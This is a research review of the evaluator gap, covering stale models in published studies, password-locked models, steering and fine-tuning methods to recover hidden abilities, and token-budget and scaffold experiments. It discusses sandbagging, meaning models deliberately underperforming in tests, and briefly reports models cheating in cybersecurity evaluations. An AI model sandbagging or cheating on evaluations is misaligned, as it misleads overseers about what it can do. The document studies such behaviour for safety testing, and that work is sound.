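These missing settings bear most directly on a capability overhang because they affect how much of the tested model's ability the researchers elicited. Temporal and tier lag compare one model with another. If a 2026 paper covers GPT-4o, its gap in points shows that the researchers studied an older model, but not what else GPT-4o could do. The median of 10.45 points therefore does not estimate the evaluator gap. An unreported setting does not prove poor elicitation, since some researchers may have turned reasoning on without mentioning it.

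To illustrate how these problems could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and apply nine downgrades that bring it down to 9.9%. The result is too rough to use as a measurement because six of the steps are estimates interpolated from other results, and the three measured ones all involve a change of model.

Readers who see only an abstract can easily miss this. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and this became more common over time. A doctor might read that AI fails at some diagnosis when the researchers tested only one cheap model without tools.

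However, Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a study's conclusions are not necessarily wrong because it tested models behind the best ones. They did not rerun any of the studies with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models further behind the best ones than papers with positive conclusions, but they did not find this. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20.

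### Converting points to months

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor give a rate of 12.5 points a year for March 2023 to April 2026. Dividing the gaps by these rates shows roughly how many years behind the papers are.

| | Points | At 14 points a year | At 12.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
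| Median gap | 10.45 | 9.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Median gap where the test date is stated | 3.52 | 3.0 months | 3.4 months |
| Growth per year of publication | 4.07 | 3.5 months | 3.9 months |

Gringras and Salahshoor also used a separate proxy that measures the gap directly in months, and its median was similar, at 10.3 months. At the recent pace, one company can release four or five main models in nine months.

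The conversion assumes that the best score rises smoothly, but it rises in jumps, and a rate for recent years may not apply to a paper from 2023. The conversion also treats differences between model tiers as differences in time. The 12.63 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 convert to about 11 months at the faster rate, although that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was three months newer than GPT-4. Finally, the index measures general ability, and progress on reading X-rays or citing case law could be much faster or slower.

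### Why researchers test old models

Medical research shows a similar lag on a simpler measure. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 papers and measured the time between the release of the newest model each paper named and the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and no study of it could have been very late by then.

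Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the average lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the model families of 2023. Moving to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing, so medical researchers do update, but too slowly to keep the lag constant.

The median lag was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the choice of model, rather than to how long trials take. Of all the trials, 62% had tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged no more than other designs.

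This evidence is weaker than it seems. A trial that began with a current model in 2023 and took three years would probably end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Leaving that group out removed many of the slowest trials from the comparison and left only 22. It is hard to tell from the data whether researchers chose an old model or their model became old while they worked.

Gringras and Salahshoor found a comparable difference, with a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on the preprint server arXiv. They assumed the same 180-day delay for both, which may exaggerate the difference. If journals typically take longer than that and preprints less, the assumption makes the gap too large for journal articles and too small for preprints.

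Cost could be another reason researchers test old models, since the best ones are often expensive to test at scale. OpenAI now gives 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. If those researchers keep testing old models, cost was probably not the main obstacle.

### An illustration of discovery and replacement

None of these studies followed how quickly people discover what a model can do. A calculation with invented numbers shows what would have to be true for fast replacement to make the overhang worse. Suppose that people find half of a model's abilities in six months of use, then half of the remainder in the next six, and so on:

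share found after t months = 1 − 2^(−t/6)

They find 20% of a model's abilities by day 58, 29% by month three, 50% by month six and 75% by month twelve. If discovery started over with each new model, replacing models every three months would leave 71% of each model's abilities undiscovered when its successor arrived, compared with 25% if models were replaced yearly.

But new models build on earlier ones. Suppose each quarterly model keeps all the abilities of the last one, and a fifth of its abilities are new. After four releases, 59% of the abilities are new, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. A company that made the same progress but released only once a year would introduce all of those new abilities in a single release.

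Let q be the share of abilities that are new and k the share of people's existing knowledge that still works on the new model. Let r be 2^(−T/6), where T is the number of months between releases. After many releases, the share u that people do not know how to use at the moment of replacement settles at the value that satisfies:

u = r × (1 − k(1 − q)(1 − u))

| Time between releases | Knowledge that carries over | Unknown at replacement | Unknown on average while the model is current |
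|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | All | 33% | 39% |
| 12 months | All | 16% | 36% |
| 3 months | Four fifths | 46% | 56% |
| 12 months | Four fifths | 18% | 40% |

If everything people know about one model applies to the next, quarterly releases leave twice as much undiscovered as yearly releases when a model is replaced, but the average amount undiscovered over time is nearly the same. A yearly model arrives with far more untried abilities, but people have longer to find them. The average depends mostly on how fast new abilities arrive and how fast people find them. If each release makes a fifth of what people know obsolete, frequent releases do much more harm, because people lose a fifth of their knowledge four times a year instead of once.

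The replacement hypothesis therefore combines two claims that are easy to confuse. Fast progress can enlarge the overhang even if releases are rare, but frequent releases add substantially to it only if people lose knowledge with each release.

### How much carries over

Most knowledge about using one model probably carries over to the next. McFadyen and colleagues used the same unmodified scaffold for all six models in their main experiment, and the newer models generally benefited more from it when they had a large token budget. Anthropic's data on experienced users also suggested that knowledge carries over.

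Some of what people learn about one model does not apply to the next. Programmers used to adjust Claude's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Anthropic removed the setting from the API version of October 2026 and recommends written instructions instead. Programs that still use the setting get an error. OpenAI warns that thinking times are not comparable between its models, so a setting that worked well on one may work poorly on the next. These losses are small, and there is no evidence that they amount to a fifth of what people know.

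McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what newer models can do, because those models make better use of larger budgets. A tester who reuses last year's procedure still gets a valid score, but the gap between that score and the model's best possible performance may be larger than it was last year.

The speed of discovery isn't fixed either. If more people search, or search better, the six months in the illustration could become three, and three months of use would then reveal half of a model's abilities instead of 29%. Doubling the number of users wouldn't achieve this if the new users mostly repeat what others have tried. AI can also do some of the searching. McFadyen and colleagues allowed each model up to 999 submissions per attempt at a task and prompted it to refine its answer or try something quite different. This works best where software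 can check the answers, and it helps less in finding an ability that nobody has thought to write a test for.

Little existing knowledge carries over to the abilities that are new in each release. Some evidence from medicine suggests that researchers study these abilities less rigorously. Systems in which models act as agents, alone or in groups, were the fastest-growing subject in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' collection, with 678 papers. Only seven of those were randomised, controlled or prospective studies, the kinds that could support using such systems on patients.

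No study has yet isolated the effect of faster model replacement on the growing gap in published evaluations. Gringras and Salahshoor list publication delay, limited access and poor reporting as possible reasons for the gap's growth, but do not estimate how much each contributes. OpenAI's releases became about three times as frequent between 2023 and 2026, while the gap grew, but models also became more capable, more numerous and harder to test.

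A better test would follow individual models. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest main model for 97 days and GPT-5.1 for only 29. Researchers could apply the same new elicitation methods to both while they remain available, and see whether GPT-5.1 has more undiscovered capabilities. One pair would prove little, because the models differ in other ways and people use methods developed for one on the other. A comparison of a dozen or more models might reveal a pattern, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already withdrawn several candidates.

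## Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Trying new elicitation methods on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would show which methods find more, but not how much they all miss, because nobody knows the most that either model can do. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves. They then know the true score and can measure how much of it a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (full score − score while hidden)

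If a model solves 60% of problems normally and 10% when its ability is hidden, a method that raises the score from 10% to 35% has recovered half the gap.

These experiments test elicitation methods, not the size of the overhang. The researchers choose how much to hide, so a method that recovers 95% of an artificial gap won't necessarily find 95% of what an ordinary model can do. Many of these experiments are also partly meant to prepare for sandbagging, the possibility that a model will underperform on purpose during a test.

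### Password-locked models

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid a model's abilities behind a password. They started with a model of about 7 billion weights and, for most tasks, trained it to do the task as well as possible. They also trained a much weaker model, usually with 1 billion weights, which did badly on the same problems. They then trained a copy of the original model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't. Finally, they tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

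Greenblatt and colleagues wanted the password to count as drawing out an ability the model already had. They say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not.

The main tasks were programming, competition math, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole worked answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

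Training a model on demonstrations from one branch of math also recovered its hidden abilities in the other branches. When both math and programming were hidden, training on programming could recover math too, even if the two had different passwords.

Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model overtook the weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result made such a test less conclusive.

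The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to check answers. In one version, they had the model make 640 attempts, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in math when the model was imitating the weakest partner, because there were too few correct answers to reinforce.

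The starting success rate matters a great deal. By a rough calculation, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gives about six correct answers in the first round. If it succeeds once in a million, there is only a 3% chance of even one success in all 50 rounds (32,000 attempts).

The models were small even for 2024, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. But elicitation took little effort, which matters for whether testers can keep up with new releases. If they know which task to check and have good demonstrations, they could probably close much of this kind of evaluator gap within days, so a new release every eight weeks would not be much of an obstacle. The gap would be harder to close if nobody has thought of the task, or if nobody can do it well enough to demonstrate it.

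### *The Elicitation Game* and reference grafting

A year later, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering failed. Steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, usually by adding a fixed amount to them. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

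Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning. It was probably the most dependable method because it doesn't require guessing how the ability is hidden. A prompt has to contain wording that the model happens to respond to, and steering has to move the right internal quantity far enough. Fine-tuning instead adjusts whatever weights reduce errors on the demonstrations.

In August 2026 Le and colleagues showed that steering can work after all if it sets an internal quantity to a chosen value instead of adding to it. They recorded a model's activations when it was showing the ability and when it was hiding it, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. If h is the model's activations at some layer, then h·v is their position along that direction. *Reference grafting* replaces this position with t, the average position when the ability shows:

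new h = h − (h·v)v + tv

In one model, the position was −28 when the ability was hidden and +68 when it showed. The ability stayed hidden until the position reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way between those values, and then appeared quite suddenly. An older method sets the position to zero, only 29% of the way, and on that model it recovered about a third of the gap on average. Earlier attempts at steering may have failed because they also moved the position too little.

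Le and colleagues tested grafting on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and then on harder cases:

| Test | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, eleven models | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning on the same eleven models | 90% to 103% |
| Programming, three models specialised in code | 92% to 105% |
| Programming, one general model | 39% |
| Direction taken from a model told to hide its ability, used on one trained to hide it | about 0% |
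| Password lock plus "circuit breaking" | −11% |

A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better after elicitation than with the password, and a negative figure means it did worse than before elicitation.

The comparison with fine-tuning favors grafting more than it appears to, because Le and colleagues generally used the password to record the model showing its ability, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues did not use it. Testers of ordinary models have no password, and without one, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap on tests of dangerous knowledge.

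However, a tester may not need much help. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction, and a direction found with grade-school science questions also worked on advanced biology. So a tester might only need to catch the model showing its ability in one harmless subject, if the model hides its abilities in other subjects the same way.

Circuit breaking is additional training that disrupts the model's activations whenever the password is absent. In Le and colleagues' version, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, although the model still did almost as well as the original with the password. This is a clear case of an evaluator gap that persists after fine-tuning, the most reliable method in the earlier comparison.

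The choice of score can also make a method seem to recover more ability than it does. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the model's preferred answer letter. But when the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

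The objection that fine-tuning may create an ability isn't very convincing for password-locked models, because the researchers know the ability is there, and one demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program. The weak model is also a rough control, because it still performed poorly after Greenblatt and colleagues trained it to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems (about 380 in programming). However, it was smaller than the strong model, so it may have learned more slowly.

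The objection is much harder to answer for an ordinary model, because no one knows in advance what it would score using its full ability. If fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raises a model's score from 20% to 60%, some of the 40-point gain may come from ability the model learned during fine-tuning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to draw the line at what a model can practically produce with a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Training that makes such answers more likely is elicitation. Training that brings new answers within reach is creation. They describe a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, with this formula:

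new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time, which would look like a new ability to anyone who asked each question once. But if the model started at one in a billion, it only reaches about one in seven million.

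Under this account, the name of the training method doesn't determine whether training elicits an ability or creates one. Reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more common, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can use examples from a better model to teach it things it would never have produced. Li and Liu concede that there is no unique way to measure what is within a model's reach. The boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the budget, as does the size of the overhang. Their paper also presents only an argument, with no new experiments.

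Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer something that a tester could calculate. They measure how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the cost of that answer is −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a surprise costs a lot. Let Lᵢ be the cost of example i just before the model trains on it, and let L_final be the average cost of a new example once training is over. Then for n examples:

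excess description length = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − n × L_final

For instance, suppose two models answer questions with four options. At first both guess, so their loss is 2 bits per question. The first model has a hidden ability, and after one example its loss drops to 0.2 bits and stays there. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls in equal steps from 2 bits to 0.2 over 1,000 examples.

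| | After 10 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability, total | 1.8 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Hidden ability, per example | 0.18 bits | 0.0018 bits |
| Ability to be taught, total | 0.1 bits | 901 bits |
| Ability to be taught, per example | 0.01 bits | 0.90 bits |

The two models start and finish with the same scores, but one took in about 500 times as much information as the other. Donoway and colleagues expect the amount of information taken in per example to fall steadily when training elicits an ability, and to rise for a while when training teaches one. If the training answers are random, the total should be close to zero, because memorising them won't help the model with new questions.

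The measure also helps explain why one demonstration can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example may be enough to show which kind of reply to give, and the model already has the ability to produce it.

Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, a later task that depended on it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is a useful check because they knew the models had the skill. But their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the result depends on the training procedure. Learning the format of an answer can also look like learning the subject, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

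*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit weights can hold 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That leaves very little room for new knowledge, so much of the improvement in those cases must have come from abilities the model already had. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

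For a safety assessment, how easily someone can get a model to do something dangerous may matter more than whether they revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. If it takes only a few examples and an afternoon, the distinction makes little practical difference.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

The question of whether training reveals existing abilities or teaches new ones has been most controversial for reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models' reasoning. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@1000 unchanged, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

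*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier study found this pattern for standard methods, with training sometimes lowering the score at large k. Its explanation is that the model never solves the problems that most need new reasoning, so it gets no reward to learn from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that imitating a stronger model does seem to raise pass@k, presumably because the stronger model's answers contain something new.

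*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can create abilities by making a model better at simple steps until it can chain them into solutions it never produced before. The model can practise these steps on easier problems, which would get around the lack of rewards.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. Training had raised a small model's score on 120 problems from the AIME, an American math competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, or about 90% of the improvement. Just making the original model start with "Alright", the trained model's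 usual first word, recovered 35% of the improvement.

The original model could evidently write most of a solution once something else had made a few decisions for it, but it couldn't make those decisions itself. Favouring the answers it was already most likely to give didn't help on the AIME problems, and using its own first choice at the points of disagreement added little. Borrowed words also affect everything after them, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Both "sharpening" and "a new ability" are therefore too simple as descriptions of this improvement. A user who had only the original model could have found the "Alright" trick, but would have had no obvious way to find the rest.

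*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, May 2026) directly challenged the sharpening view. During reinforcement learning, Deng added to each math problem a wrong solution that a smaller model had written for a different problem. The idea was that the model could neither copy nor correct such a draft, so it would have to reason for itself. The model received no drafts at test time. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved rose from 58.4% for the original model to 72.6% after training, and the share for AIME 2026 rose from 62.7% to 71.7%. If training had only sharpened the model, these scores should not have risen.

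Those numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Deng also had two language models judge the reasoning behind 174 correct answers to problems that at least one of the comparison models had never solved. The reasoning was judged valid or mostly valid for only eight. On AIME 2024 the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the experiment used only one learner and one subject.

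One problem is better evidence of a new ability. The original model never got the right answer in 4,096 attempts, while the trained one got it 74 times, five of them with a fully valid derivation. But ordinary reinforcement learning without the drafts also produced a few valid solutions to that problem. If both kinds of training gave the model a new ability here, the drafts were not necessary for it.

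The sharpening view still describes much ordinary reinforcement learning, though it does not always hold. Whether training sharpens existing abilities or creates new ones also affects whether the overhang is growing. If developers mainly use reinforcement learning to make existing abilities reliable, they are closing part of the evaluator gap before they release a model, as one of the sceptics on LessWrong argued. If the training creates new abilities, they may include some that nobody has tested for.

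### How much applies to ordinary models

A password lock may be unusually easy to undo because researchers add it to a finished model with a little extra training. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that applied simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that had it added later. The difference is modest, but a toy task can't show how large it would be in a frontier model.

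A bigger difference is that the locked model has been trained to use the hidden ability. It already gives good answers when the prompt contains the password, so fine-tuning on a few examples only has to switch it from one learned way of answering to another. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that good answers may be less "salient" in an ordinary model, and that fine-tuning might then need many more examples. The locked model's bad answers also imitate a weaker model's real attempts at the problems, so some of them are correct. Reinforcement learning can start from these successes, but an ordinary model might produce none.

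An ability no one has asked a model to use may resemble the second case more than the first. A model could know two techniques from different branches of mathematics but never have combined them. Fine-tuning would then have no practised behaviour to switch on and, if no mathematician had combined them either, no demonstrations to train on. High recovery rates on locked models are therefore good evidence that testers can find abilities training has suppressed, but much weaker evidence that they can find abilities nobody has used. Fine-tuning can also miss what a model could do with better tools, a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

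## Experiments that change tools, scaffolds or compute

Researchers can test how much tools, scaffolds and token budgets matter by keeping an ordinary model's weights fixed and changing only how they use it. If a new method raises the model's score by 10 points, the old method left an overhang of at least 10 points. These experiments don't depend on an artificially hidden ability, and most of them avoid the question of whether training taught the model something new. But they can't show how much overhang remains.

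### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a math test may be a bigger achievement than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. To compare improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They calculate this *compute-equivalent gain* in four steps:

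1. Measure the score of a model that took an amount C of computation to train.
2. Add the new method, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach the second score without the new method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On tests of factual knowledge, math and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain on these tests is at least 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times its training compute. It did not improve noticeably at translation, even though it had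 a translation tool.

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The largest gain, over 3,900, came from training GPT-3 to follow instructions, but this training brought no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some methods made each answer at least 100 times more expensive.

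Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any one of these estimates. A calculator mainly improves a model's arithmetic, whereas 20 times more training compute improves nearly all its abilities. Many of the methods also involved fine-tuning, so the model may have learned some of the measured ability rather than already having it. Davidson and colleagues also found that asking newer models to reason step by step produced smaller gains. Developers now train models to reason this way, so users get much of that gain without asking for it.

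A more recent estimate covers only inference compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that using about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) gives about the same benefit as using 10 times as much training compute. The rate varies between tasks, with larger models gaining more from each token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gaining more on easy ones.

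### Giving the same model more tokens

The most detailed recent evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and published their study in June 2026. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow, on five tests:

- **FrontierMath** contains expert-level math problems.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** has difficult questions from many academic subjects.
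- **TerminalBench** has tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- **SWE-Bench Pro** asks for changes to real software.
- **HealthBench** consists of medical conversations, which another model grades with marking schemes that doctors wrote.

Adding earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were run on all seven tests.

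Each of the six models tried each task ten times, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary so that it could work beyond the limits of its memory. It could submit answers repeatedly. In five of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the tokens ran out, when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer or, in the attempts with feedback, when it got the answer right.

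The table compares scores at these budgets with scores at the largest budget that other testers typically use. The last column divides the gain in score by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased, to show roughly how much ten times as many tokens would add.

| Test | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Increase | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
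| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens help with math and academic questions. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is the clearest case where they don't help, since 625 times the usual budget added almost nothing. The gain on TerminalBench, which tests software tasks, was also very small, but the models had only 1.4 times the usual budget. Relative to that increase, scores rose nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because it covers such a short range, but all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit.

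The typical budgets are uncertain too. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or the number of steps, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent in tokens. Of the 61 sources they checked for testing limits, 42 gave no token limit.

The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 problems. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of these problems in training. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence because the researchers used 100 of its questions. On both tests the gain varied widely between models, with a reported spread of 10 to 11 points around the average.

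### Checking the press figures

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports larger gains than the table, with success rates rising by about 25% on the two software tests and about 22% on math and academic tasks. Both figures come from AISI's own summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*. They don't contradict the table because they measure something different.

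AISI started counting at 1 million tokens, regardless of the budgets other testers use. Some published tests of software skills already allow 7 or even 16 million tokens, so most of the 25% falls within budgets already in use. Compared with a limit of 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, stopping at 1 million lowers the score a lot, but stopping at 7.3 million lowers it by only about a point.

The percentages also appear to be relative increases rather than percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average, so going from 1 million to 5 million can't have added 22 points for the same models. On FrontierMath, a rise from about 51% to 62.5% is a gain of 11.7 points, or a relative increase of 23%.

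### Cybersecurity

All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit on AISI's 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. McFadyen and colleagues counted a rise of about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget as improvement, which is a low bar. AISI's earlier *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Models in that study solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

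The other cybersecurity test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, and three of the five models that tried it were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, probably because it could not get much further. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps, so a flat curve alone doesn't show whether a model is stuck or has nearly finished.

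### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model

A model generally needs more tokens for a task that takes a person longer. AISI found this pattern in 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, even when it counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. If a task takes a person twice as long, the model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. This makes little difference to an old model, which would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

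Suppose an older model can solve 30 out of 100 tasks, each with fewer than 2.5 million tokens. A newer model can solve 80, but 30 of those need more than 2.5 million. If a test limits both models to 2.5 million tokens per task, they score 30 and 50. The test understates the newer model's capability by 30 tasks, and the gap between the models appears to be 20 tasks instead of 50.

AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

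On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, newer models did not clearly gain more points from extra tokens than older ones. In four of the six tests where McFadyen and colleagues measured token use on solved tasks, newer models used fewer tokens, which makes a small token budget go further. Newer models also did worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

Where the pattern holds, the evaluator gap grows with each model generation if testers keep the same budget. This supports the claim that the overhang is growing, but here the cause is better models, not frequent releases.

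### What counts as a success

McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the submitted answers was right. With feedback, the model might have learned that several earlier answers were wrong before it found the right one. Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give this feedback, and without it would have several answers and no way to tell which was correct.

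The researchers also tried counting only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback. This lowered scores on most tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The main results therefore show what a model can achieve, which is often more than a person would get from it in everyday use. That is the relevant measure for some safety questions, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

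Dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts changed which tests improved most. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had not helped, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. That share rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and by 3 to 6 points on the other three tests. The extra attempts help on HealthBench only if someone can pick out the best answer. Newer models benefited less from separate attempts on all five tests.

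An answer that passes an automatic check may still be of little use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers of open-source software to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repairs. Many changes that passed the test were not good enough for the maintainers to accept. Models can also pass by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations, so some of the raw scores may be too high.

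### Changing the scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so their study can't show what a better one would add. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and finds that changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with public weights, by up to 15. Epoch considers the choice of scaffold the biggest single influence on the score. It substantially upgraded its own scaffold for this test in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so models tested since then may have an advantage over those tested earlier.

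Public leaderboard results also show gains from better scaffolds, though the gains may be shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the SWE-bench results of the best model in a minimal scaffold with those of the best agent anyone had built. In late 2024, the best agent's success rate was almost 40% higher. The gap has since narrowed. AISI isn't sure whether scaffolds now matter less, the test has become too easy, or people need more time to build good scaffolds for the latest models. The comparison also doesn't strictly hold the model fixed, because the best agent at a given date may not have used the newest model.

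*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It found almost no difference in time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of its data. In 50.7% of the samples, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with a simple loop of acting and checking the result. In only 14.5% of the samples, GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. Neither difference was statistically significant.

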